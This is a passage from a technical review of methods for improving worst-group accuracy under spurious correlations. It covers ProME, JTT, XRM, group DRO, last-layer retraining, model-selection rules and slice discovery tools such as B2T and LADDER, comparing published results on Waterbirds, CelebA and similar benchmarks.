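To form the environments, ProME averages the features of each class, scaled to length one, to get a prototype $\mu_y$. It then computes a margin for every training example:

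$$s(x, y) = \cos(\Phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\Phi(x), \mu_{y'}),$$

where $y'$ is the other class. An image with a low margin looks unusually like the wrong class. After a short period of ordinary training, ProME splits the data at the median margin. Training then continues with the average loss of the two halves plus a penalty, which combines the IRM penalty with the variance of the two losses. Finally, ProME fits a new last layer to several saved states of the network and keeps the pair with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

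Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage on Waterbirds, keeping the second stage the same. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

| First stage | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Environments from the network being trained, split by margin | 78.85% ± 3.56 | 90.34% ± 1.75 |
| Environments from the network being trained, split by loss | 81.15% ± 1.11 | 91.59% ± 1.21 |
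| Environments from a separate, frozen network, split by margin | 68.95% ± 3.39 | 90.60% ± 0.95 |
| No penalty | 72.95% ± 1.02 | 90.71% ± 1.66 |

Before the repair, taking the environments from the network being trained instead of a frozen one raises worst-group accuracy by almost ten points. After the repair, the frozen version is ahead by 0.26 points, far less than the variation between runs. The repair also reduces the spread across the whole table from 12.2 points to 1.25. On CivilComments, with a shortened training schedule, the spread fell from 9.98 points to 0.34.

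The row without a penalty is the more direct test of whether inferred groups help at all. Since the two halves are equally large, the average of their losses equals the ordinary average loss, and the environments have no influence. That version gains 17.8 points from the repair and ends 0.37 points above the version with margin-based environments. On this evidence, the inferred environments gave no benefit beyond that of a new last layer.

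Three runs are too few to rule out a small benefit, though. The standard error of that 0.37-point difference is about 1.4 points, so the test could miss a two-point advantage for either version. The test also covers only one way of inferring groups, and a weak one. Even if all 240 training images with mismatched bird and background fall in the low-margin half, they make up only 10% of it, whereas such images make up almost half of JTT's error set. Wang and colleagues report that such images form 68% of the low-margin environment, but this must refer to test images, where mismatches are much more common.

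The second stage also had ample data, with true labels for roughly 130 waterbirds on land that the network had never seen, more than twice as many as in the training set. Purer groups, such as XRM's, might still help a developer with fewer labels when combined with group DRO, but ProME's experiments do not test that combination.

ProME's environments are unlikely to explain its lead over DFR in the headline results. ProME's average worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments is 87.0%, compared with 83.8% for DFR. The lead is 0.2 points on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 8.6 on CivilComments, where the first-stage versions barely differed after repair. The DFR figures also come from another team, which used its own protocol, and ProME's own Waterbirds result is 90.3% in the matched comparison but 93.1% in the headline.

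### When last-layer retraining fails

Last-layer retraining needs enough examples of the rarest group, and the network should not have trained on them. Wang and colleagues kept ProME's features fixed and fitted the last layer to group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Both versions used true group labels.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Last layer fitted to training data | Last layer fitted to validation data |
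|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 73.80% | 92.48% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 87.61% | 89.44% |

On Waterbirds, the repair loses 18.7 points when it has to use the training data, even though every label is correct. This is probably because the network has already memorized the 56 images in the smallest group. Their features then separate the classes well even if the layer relies on the background, so refitting the layer corrects little. The loss is only 1.8 points on CelebA, and in six versions of the coloured digits the loss approached zero as the smallest group grew.

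The comparison does not separate the two possible causes, because the Waterbirds validation set has both unseen images and more of the rare ones. Either way, a developer who labels the groups in an existing training set and refits the last layer on it may gain little. Setting some rare examples aside before the first training run would avoid reusing them, but there are only 56, so very few would be left for either training or refitting.

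A new last layer also cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. In the example with two features, no choice of weights would help if $b$ were missing. The CelebA experiments show a mild version of this problem. Refitting the last layer of a single saved network reached 86.94%, while refitting several saved networks and choosing among them reached 89.31% and 89.87% with two different sets of candidates. The refitting procedure was the same throughout, so the difference of two to three points came from the features.

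## How much accuracy the methods recover at equal label access

Pezeshki and colleagues compared methods at each level of label access in the XRM paper, using their own runs and published results. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The recovered share is the fraction of the gap between ERM at the same level of access and group DRO (80.5%) that a method closes.

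| True group labels | Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and validation | Group DRO | 80.5% | 100% |
| Only in validation | ERM | 64.3% | 0% |
| | Learning from Failure | 68.9% | 28% |
| | EIIL | 73.4% | 56% |
| | JTT | 76.2% | 73% |
| | AFR | 78.6% | 88% |
| Nowhere | Learning from Failure | 56.9% | −42% |
| | JTT | 58.9% | −30% |
| | ERM | 63.9% | 0% |
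| | BAM | 79.8% | 96% |
| | XRM | 80.4% | 99% |

JTT recovers most of group DRO's gain when it has validation group labels, but does worse than ERM without them. Results for EIIL without group labels are available on only three of the datasets, and it does worse than ERM on all three. XRM uses no group labels at all and does about as well as group DRO.

In the XRM paper's table, BAM, another method for finding groups, is 21 points ahead of JTT, and even ERM is ahead of JTT, although the paper's text calls JTT the second-best method without access to group labels. BAM's average depends heavily on CivilComments, where it scores 79.3% and group DRO scores 73.8%. On the other three datasets, BAM averages 80.0%, XRM 83.1% and group DRO 82.7%.

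The 17-point fall for JTT can't be attributed to a single change, because the two rows come from different sources. Most of the first row repeats the JTT paper's results, while the second is identical to the results of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which used its own search for settings. On CivilComments, the JTT paper reports that JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, but Pezeshki and colleagues list 69.5% for ERM and 64.3% for JTT.

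### What tuning for average accuracy costs

A cleaner test keeps the method and the research team the same and changes only how the team chooses the settings. Liu and colleagues ran this test on three methods that need no group labels in training. The table shows each method's worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group / average | CelebA: tuned for worst group / average |
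|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% / 62.0% | 64.4% / 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% / 44.1% | 77.2% / 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% / 62.5% | 81.1% / 40.6% |

JTT loses 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it is tuned for average accuracy. The settings that help the rare group usually hurt the average. JTT's average on CelebA, for example, is almost eight points below ERM's. A developer who looks only at the average will therefore prefer settings that make JTT behave like ERM. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and longer training, both of which let a network fit the rare examples by memorizing them.

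JTT's 62.5% on Waterbirds is also below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues report for ERM, but they also tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. Group labels on the validation set help even ERM, which doesn't use groups in training. In Pezeshki and colleagues' runs, choosing ERM's settings with true group labels raised its average over the four datasets from 63.9% to 66.9%, and its CivilComments result from 67.2% to 74.0%.

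Newer results on hospital data show a similar loss. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* includes tests on GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, with groups defined by age and sex. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with validation labels and 67.2% without them, and AFR's was 87.6% and 52.7%. ERM's was 93.3%, only two points below its average accuracy, so there was little to improve. A developer without group labels could not have known this, and using either method would have greatly lowered the model's worst-group accuracy.

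### How many validation labels are enough

JTT needs only a small labelled set for tuning. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set (119 images) was enough, but worst-group accuracy dropped by about eleven points with a twentieth. The table caption in the JTT paper attributes this drop to CelebA, but it appears in the Waterbirds results.

The Waterbirds validation set has extra images of the rare groups, so those 119 include about 13 waterbirds on land. A random sample with the training proportions would need about 1,100 images to include that many. With 13 images, each mistake changes the group's measured accuracy by almost eight points. The result was lower with a fifth of the set (84.0%) than with a tenth, which suggests that differences of a few points here are noise.

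### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Developers without group labels still have class labels, and accuracy on the worst class is a much better guide for choosing a model than average accuracy. The evidence comes from SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that covers images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on the validation set and reran it with three random seeds. They repeated this at all three levels of label access, training more than 10,000 models. Where group labels were missing, methods that need groups used the classes instead.

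They also tested rules for deciding when to stop training. For each rule, the table gives the drop in worst-group test accuracy compared with an oracle that always stops at the best point.

| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| Highest class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
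| Highest AUROC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.2 | −8.4 |
| Highest average accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −13.7 | −15.0 |

Across all methods, choosing models by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy cost less than two points on average.

In Liu and colleagues' results on CelebA, ERM correctly classifies 89.1% of blond women but 47.2% of blond men. Men are only about 6% of the blond class, so accuracy on the whole class is about 87% despite the low accuracy on men. Ranking models by accuracy on the blond class still tends to rank them by accuracy on blond men, because a model that predicts "blond" more often improves on both groups.

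The rule should work less well when a change that raises accuracy on one group in a class lowers it on another. For example, a model that relies more on the background gets better at classifying waterbirds on water and worse at classifying waterbirds on land. In data with the training proportions, waterbirds on water make up 95% of their class, so worst-class accuracy could favour a model that relies on the background. This problem can't be seen on Waterbirds because its validation set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds.

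A good selection rule also doesn't rescue every method. The next table shows worst-group accuracy in SubpopBench with no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 60.1% |
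| Group DRO on classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 66.1% |

JTT's average over all 12 datasets is about the same as ERM's. CRT, which keeps ERM's features and refits the last layer with the classes balanced, beats both by about six points. JTT's largest gain is on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, from 41.7% to 60.4%, but CRT reaches 74.6% there. Without group labels, balancing the classes is therefore worth trying before JTT.

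Missing labels lowered accuracy by less than two points on average in this benchmark, so they probably don't explain all of JTT's poor results. The sixteen random combinations may have included few that suit a method as sensitive as JTT.

Yang and colleagues also found that current methods help with only some kinds of failure. Without group labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy fairly consistently when the main problem was a spurious attribute or a rare class. They helped little when an attribute was merely rare, and did worse than ERM when the test data contained attribute values missing from the training data. On several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy also had lower precision on the worst class. A medical model like this might miss fewer patients in the rare group but raise more false alarms.

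Another option is to select a classifier by its confidence on unlabelled data from where it will be used. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, cluster the test inputs and pick the classifier with the highest average confidence for each cluster. They suggest also choosing between settings by which classifier is picked most often. This requires confidence to track accuracy on the rare groups, but a network that relies on the background can confidently misclassify a waterbird on land. Adjusting its confidence on data like the training set, as they do, might not correct this, because relying on the background usually works there.

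### Newer tables and partly known groups

The 2026 tables in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* provide little independent confirmation of the benchmark on the four usual datasets. The paper marks its results for ERM, JTT and CVaR DRO without group labels as reproduced, but they match Yang and colleagues' figures to the last digit, including the standard deviations. The tests on hospital data are new.

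The paper's own method, MARLA, loses little accuracy without group labels. Its published average over the four datasets is 79.6% with validation group labels and 78.6% when tuned by worst-class accuracy. MARLA gives more weight to held-out examples where an ERM model assigns the correct class a low probability, and corrects the model's outputs only along the few feature directions in which those examples vary most. Methods that start from a model's errors therefore need not lose as much accuracy as JTT and AFR do.

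The same paper tests a case in which developers know only some of the groups. On CivilComments, they had labels for one identity, but the test covered all of them. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 48.0%. JTT, tuned with the available labels, reached about 58% whichever of three identities was labeled. Group DRO, which also trained on those labels, reached 66.7%, 62.9% and 63.3%. JTT therefore recovered between 52% and 65% of Group DRO's gain over ERM.

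### The same validation labels for every method

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) provide the best comparison at equal label access in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. They ran every method themselves and tuned each one on the same validation sets with true group labels. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars (which has several spurious attributes) and two four-class datasets of their own. SpuCoAnimals contains birds and dogs against different backgrounds, and SpuCoSun contains scenes with generated objects added. The table shows worst-group accuracy. SPARE clusters the first network's early outputs within each class, then balances the clusters by sampling.

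| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | CelebA (4) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) | Average | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 56.8% | 0% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 61% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 86% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 76.5% | 96% |
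| SSA | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 79.1% | 109% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 77.3% | 100% |

SSA and DFR, which train on the validation labels, recover all of group DRO's gain on average. SPARE recovers nearly all of it, while JTT and EIIL, which use the same labels only for tuning, recover less. A developer who already has a labelled validation set will usually get more accuracy from training on it than from using it only for tuning. Sampling equal numbers from each true group also beats group DRO on average, at 79.8%, which again shows that a method can recover more than 100% of group DRO's gain.

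JTT and SPARE do worse when the network learns the shortcut slowly. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun. In one, the spurious attribute of each class is a single kind of object, such as a golf ball. In the other, it is one of three kinds, such as a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball, which a network learns more slowly. JTT scored 63.5% on the first version and 55.8% on the second, and SPARE scored 66.3% and 62.2%. On the second version, the network used to infer the groups had partly learned the scenes by the time it supplied them, so more of the rare examples ended up among the majority.

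EIIL scored 64.4% on the first version and 65.9% on the second. On the slower version, it trails the best method that uses true group labels by only four points and is slightly ahead of group DRO, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as far behind the methods with true labels.

### Tuning with more groups and classes

Choosing settings becomes harder as the number of groups and classes grows. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the worst combination of settings within the tested ranges reached at most 30% of the best combination's worst-group accuracy. The difference was larger on the three datasets with more groups or classes. One likely reason is that these datasets have several rare groups with low accuracy, and a setting that helps one may not help the others.

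Good tuning can also change conclusions about a whole dataset. An earlier study found low worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for many methods, because correcting one shortcut made another worse. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings per method and improved on those results by 23% on average and by up to 37%.

Even after tuning, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger on datasets with more groups. In the published figures, the gap averaged over the eight methods other than ERM is 3 to 7 points on the datasets with four groups, about 13 on those with eight, and 15 on SpuCoSun. The datasets also differ in other ways, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can change the number of groups while keeping everything else the same.

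Tuning takes especially large amounts of computation for methods that infer groups, because each combination of settings requires new groups and a new model trained on them. Joshi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning other methods. They propose checking the inferred groups directly by measuring how often the method correctly sorts validation examples into majority and minority. This measure rose with final worst-group accuracy, though less clearly for SPARE. Using it avoids training the second model for each combination. The check still needs true group labels, whereas XRM chooses its settings by counting flipped labels.

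### Why shares from different studies cannot be averaged

The next table, sorted by label access, lists the share each method recovered in its own study. Each cell gives the worst-group accuracy of ERM, the method and group DRO, then the recovered share.

| True group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, but second-stage settings from earlier work that used them | GEORGE | 63.3 / 76.2 / 90.7: 47% | 40.3 / 53.7 / 89.3: 27% |
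| | EIIL | 60.3 / 78.7 / 84.6: 76% | – |
| Nowhere | XRM | 66.4 / 88.1 / 86.5: 108% | 54.3 / 89.1 / 88.3: 102% |
| Only for tuning | JTT | 72.6 / 86.7 / 91.4: 75% | 47.2 / 81.1 / 88.9: 81% |
| | AGRO | 90.2 / 96.2 / 97.7: 80% | 39.6 / 69.2 / 86.8: 63% |
| For a small set, also used in training | BARACK | 60.6 / 89.6 / 90.9: 96% | 39.7 / 83.8 / 89.3: 89% |
| | SSA | 72.6 / 89.0 / 89.2: 99% | 47.2 / 89.8 / 88.5: 103% |

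Averaging these shares would combine fractions of different quantities, because ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.3% to 90.2% across the studies. JTT's accuracy of 86.7% is a recovered share of 75% with its own study's baselines, but it would be 85% with the GEORGE study's baselines and 101% with the XRM study's.

Besides tuning, the starting network also affects results. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently when networks were pretrained on a larger and more varied image collection, which helps explain why ERM already scores 90.2% in the AGRO study.

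Baselines can differ even within one paper. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as 63.2% in one table and 48.0% in another. Its table for methods with validation labels lists JTT's original result of 86.7% on Waterbirds next to an ERM result of 69.1% from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which makes JTT's gain look like 17.6 points instead of the 14.1 in the original study.

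Average accuracies have a similar problem, because they depend on how the groups are weighted. Pezeshki and colleagues list 97.3% for ERM on Waterbirds in one row and 83.5% in another, a gap that overstates the difference between the models. Liu and colleagues' ERM model averages 97.3% when each group counts by its share of the training data, but it would score about 86% if every test image counted equally, because half of the test images show a bird on the unusual background.

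## Training on a failure category that a tool has found

A slice discovery tool returns examples on which a model often fails, sometimes with a short description such as "waterbirds in a bamboo forest". Before training on that category, a developer has to check that the failure is real and that the description fits it, and then find the training examples that belong to the category. A mistake at any step can lead to training on the wrong examples.

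### Confirming the slice on fresh data

A tool that compares many slices and reports the worst one can find a failure where none exists. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% everywhere, and a tool examines 50 arbitrary, non-overlapping slices of 40 examples each. Any one slice has a 1.55% chance of containing nine or more errors, which would put its accuracy at 77.5% or less. The chance that at least one of the 50 looks this bad is

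$$1 - (1 - 0.0155)^{50} \approx 0.54.$$

In about half of such searches, then, the worst slice shows an accuracy of 77.5% or less although nothing is wrong with it.

Testing on new examples can show whether the failure is real. On 40 new examples, a slice with a true accuracy of 90% would again score 77.5% or less only 1.5% of the time. But a slice with a true accuracy of 75% would score that low only 70% of the time, so the test would miss a real failure 30% of the time. With 100 new examples and a cutoff of 83%, false alarms and missed failures would each occur about 2% of the time. If the category makes up 1% of the data, finding 100 members requires searching about 10,000 new examples.

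Real tools exaggerate a model's error rate on a slice more than this example suggests, because they choose the slice's members partly by whether the model got them wrong. Just Train Twice is the extreme case, since its slice is the set of examples the first model got wrong, and that model's accuracy on them is zero by definition. To test a slice on fresh data, a developer needs a way to assign new examples to it without knowing whether the model gets them right.

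*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes Edisa, a tool for text classifiers that clusters examples by their features, the model's predicted probabilities, and the difference between those probabilities and the correct label. For new text the label is unknown, so Edisa sums over the possible labels and assigns the example to a cluster by its features and prediction. An annotator can then label the assigned examples and measure the model's accuracy on them.

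### Whether the description names the failure

A model may fail on the examples in a slice yet do well on the category they suggest. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. They used two discovery tools, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, and a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. Each method produced 20 slices, covering aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

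Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices and described the kind of image they thought the model failed on. The researchers then searched for images matching each description, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

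| Source of the slices | Descriptions that named a real failure |
|---|---|
| Random misclassified images | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| DOMINO | 73% |
| All three | 51% |

Only the difference between DOMINO and the random baseline was statistically significant. Accuracy measured on only 15 images has a standard error of about 12 percentage points when accuracy is 70%, so some of the individual verdicts are probably wrong. The matching images came from the same collection that the tools had searched, which may have made the descriptions look more accurate than they would on new data.

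Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the images in a slice clearly belonged together. They were correct 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the description, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. This can happen because the tools preferentially select images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 70% of all photographs containing it, and also in 70% of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza. A tool could fill a slice of 20 with 15 of the 60 pizza photographs that the model got wrong and five that it got right. Every image would fit the description and accuracy on the slice would be 25%, even though the model detects broccoli on pizza as often as it detects broccoli in general.

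People also often described the same slice differently. The three participants who saw a slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two tools, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people images that contradict their description, to help them correct it before anyone acts on it.

Language models raise the same problem. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports two wrong answers from GPT-5. The model answered that Montreal is further north than London, and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. It would make both mistakes if it treated colder places as more northern. To confirm that it does, a developer would need to test many more pairs of cities, including pairs chosen without knowing how the model answers.

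B2T (bias-to-text), a system from Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, builds part of this check into its search. It writes a caption for each misclassified validation image and extracts common keywords for each class. It then scores every keyword with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The score of keyword $a$ is

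$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \text{sim}(a, x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \text{sim}(a, x),$$

where $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ contain the class's misclassified and correctly classified images. For waterbirds, "bird" fits both sets about equally well and scores −0.09, while "bamboo forest" scores 3.61. Across the keywords for this class, a higher score went with lower accuracy on the matching images (a correlation of −0.95).

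The captions and scores come from the same validation images, so a developer still has to confirm a keyword on fresh data. The keyword that matters on CelebA, "man", scored 1.06, just above Kim and colleagues' cutoff of 1.0.

A keyword can also score high without being literally accurate. In one comparison, the highest-scoring keyword for landbirds is "seagull" (3.10), but the Waterbirds dataset counts gulls as waterbirds. The captioning model probably labeled some landbirds as seagulls because of the water behind them. The classifier fails on landbirds with a water background, and "beach" (2.45) and "water" (1.51) describe that group better.

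### Finding the category's members in the training data

Once a description is confirmed, a developer needs a person or program (a labeller) to mark which training examples fit it. A text search often isn't enough. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that seems to make more mistakes on comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

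SemSlicer turns a criterion into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every comment. A larger model can label a few examples for the prompt so that a smaller model can process the whole dataset. Someone has to decide where the category ends. For example, SemSlicer included in the category a comment about political regression in Turkey, which may have nothing to do with the classifier's failure.

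As with guessed group labels, even a small rate of false alarms makes a rare category very impure. If the category makes up a share $b$ of the data, and the labeller finds a share $r$ of its members and wrongly marks a share $f$ of everything else, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

With $b$ = 1% and a recall of 90%, precision is 15% if the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the examples outside the category, 48% if it wrongly marks 1%, and 90% if it wrongly marks 0.1%. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be about as low as the category's share of the data for half of the marked examples to be correct.

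In experiments on known groups, SSA's guesses for blond men, made with few labels, and Kumar's flags on Waterbirds both had a precision just under 40% and a recall of 70% or more. Training on these guesses and flags recovered most of the gain from true labels, so these figures are a sensible rough target. They are not strict requirements, since one version of GEORGE's clusters on CelebA worked well with much lower precision.

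Checking 100 marked examples by hand gives a reasonable estimate of precision. Recall is harder to measure by sampling. If a labeller misses 30% of a category that makes up 1% of the data, only about three in every 1,000 unmarked examples belong to it. An easier way to measure recall is to run the labeller on category members that annotators found independently, such as those from the test on fresh data, and count how many it marks.

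A developer can also train a labeller on a few human judgements. In Zhang and colleagues' method, an annotator labels a few examples as members or non-members, and a small classifier learns from them. The classifier then selects the examples with the least certain predictions, the annotator labels those, and the process repeats. The classifier's inputs are features from Llama 3.1, an open language model, or from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses Llama's features so that only a few are active at a time.

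Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. The table shows their best results for "disagree", a slice based on readers' reactions to a comment.

| Features | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Labels used | Share of available labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 | 2% |
| Llama | Linear | 81.0% | 3,500 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 | 12% |
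| Sparse autoencoder | Linear | 83.0% | 1,000 | 8% |

The paper's main claim is that 2–10% of the available slice labels is enough, but two of these four combinations needed more. The neural network that needed only 250 labels also required careful tuning. For slices of comments that mention an identity, such as "female" or "christian", a few hundred labels were enough for high accuracy. In the same test, accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels, probably because the comments in each have few words in common.

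These accuracies don't show whether the labels are good enough for training. If a category made up 5% of the comments and the classifier were 85.8% accurate on both members and non-members, only 24% of the comments it marked would belong to the category. A classifier that marked no comments would be 95% accurate. Zhang and colleagues don't report precision or recall, and they didn't retrain the toxicity classifier. People had also defined the slices in advance, so the experiment tests how efficiently one can find the members of a known category.

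### Systems that describe a failure and train on it

B2T both extracts keywords from captions and uses them to retrain the model. CLIP compares each training image with prompts containing the keywords, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", and assigns the image to the closest group. Group DRO then trains on these groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Waterbirds and MetaShift, a dataset in which cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. The percentages after MetaShift are the weight of the minority groups in training.

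| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, keyword groups | Group DRO, true labels | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 101% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 103% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 88% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 97% |
| MetaShift, 2 classes, 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 94% |
| MetaShift, 10 classes, 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% | – |
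| MetaShift, 10 classes, 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 64% |
| MetaShift, 10 classes, 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% | 63% |

On CelebA and Waterbirds, the keyword groups work as well as true labels, and the small differences are within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues took the comparison figures from an earlier paper, so the shares of the gain recovered on these two datasets are approximate. With ten classes, group DRO gains less than four points even with true labels, so the shares recovered in that case are unreliable.

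The search for keywords is automatic, but the results also depend on human input. Kim and colleagues knew which attribute mattered in each benchmark and used it to combine the keywords into man or not for CelebA and land or water for Waterbirds. They chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with true group labels, following the protocol of the original group DRO experiments. For a new dataset, a developer would have to decide which keywords belong together and label the groups in a validation set.

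This decision is much easier, though, when the tool describes the group in words. XRM and EIIL return groups without a description of what separates them, whereas anyone who reads "bamboo forest" can see that it describes the background. Kim and colleagues likewise say that people should make the final judgement.

LADDER relies less on single keywords. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to propose explanations for a classifier's errors. LADDER works as follows:

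1. Convert the classifier's features into a space that images and text share.
2. For each class, subtract the average features of the misclassified images from those of the correctly classified ones, and retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to the difference. The sentences come from image captions or radiology reports.
3. Have GPT-4o suggest attributes on which the classifier may rely, with several test sentences for each.
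4. Measure how well each image fits the test sentences, and check whether the error rate is at least 10% higher on images without the attribute than on the class as a whole.
5. Label every held-out image as having the attribute or not, balance the data accordingly, and fit a new last layer for each suggested attribute.

For the chest X-rays with pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mention chest tubes, the same shortcut a radiologist had found by reviewing errors. The language model receives only text, and using it cost about $28 in total.

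At test time, LADDER finds the attribute that best fits the image and uses the final classification layer balanced for that attribute. This makes sense for an image of a waterbird in a bamboo forest, because the layer balanced for bamboo is the right one. An X-ray without a chest tube fits the sentences about tubes poorly, so LADDER may choose another layer for the patients on whom the tube shortcut fails.

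Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER outperforms earlier methods at finding and correcting failures. In one comparison, they used the same correction method with slices from three tools, DOMINO, Facts and LADDER. LADDER's slices gave the highest worst-group accuracy, which supports the view that retraining works better with better group labels.

### Choosing how to retrain

Some failures come from mislabeled examples, which need correct labels rather than more weight in training. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, B2T found the keyword "bee" among misclassified images labeled "fly", and the images did show bees. Giving these images more weight would teach the model the wrong class. A developer should therefore check a sample of labels before choosing a training method.

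If the labels are correct but the category is uncertain, group DRO is safer than reweighting or subsampling, because it does not keep giving extra weight to a small group that the model already classifies well. Kim and colleagues tested a pointless category by adding the keyword "face" to "man" on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 90.0% with "face" and 90.4% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. They tested only one keyword on one dataset, but the result is consistent with how group DRO works.

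Last-layer retraining is quick and suits a developer with enough held-out members of the category. *CASPER* (2026), which reviews slice discovery tools, reports that LADDER did better by fitting the model to balanced data than by reweighting the examples. Fitting the last layer to the original training data is less dependable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares this version with group DRO, using true group labels for both. On Waterbirds the two are almost equal (90.2% and 90.6%), but on CelebA last-layer retraining reaches 80.7% and group DRO 89.3%.

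With ProME's features, the pattern was reversed, and the poor result was on Waterbirds. So how well the new layer works with reused training data depends on the network that supplies the features. A developer can easily check its performance by testing it on held-out members of the category.

None of these methods can make up for missing examples. Kim and colleagues applied an ImageNet classifier to photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes. The keywords for its errors included "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves, because wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places and stoves often use an open fire. If the training set contains few such objects, giving them more weight makes the model train more heavily on the same few images. It is better to collect new photographs, and the developer can use the confirmed description to decide which ones.

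A developer can also act on a slice without retraining. Hua and colleagues improve a text classifier by flipping its predictions on error-prone examples or having it decline to answer them. With two classes, flipping helps only if accuracy on the slice is below 50%. It would raise accuracy from 40% to 60%, but lower it from 70% to 30%. Declining to answer is safer when accuracy is low but above 50%, provided a person can handle those cases.

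### Groups that were not the target

Correcting one failure can make another worse, as training with negation labels did on MultiNLI. A developer should therefore test the old and new models on other known groups, the other discovered slices, and a random sample of the remaining data.

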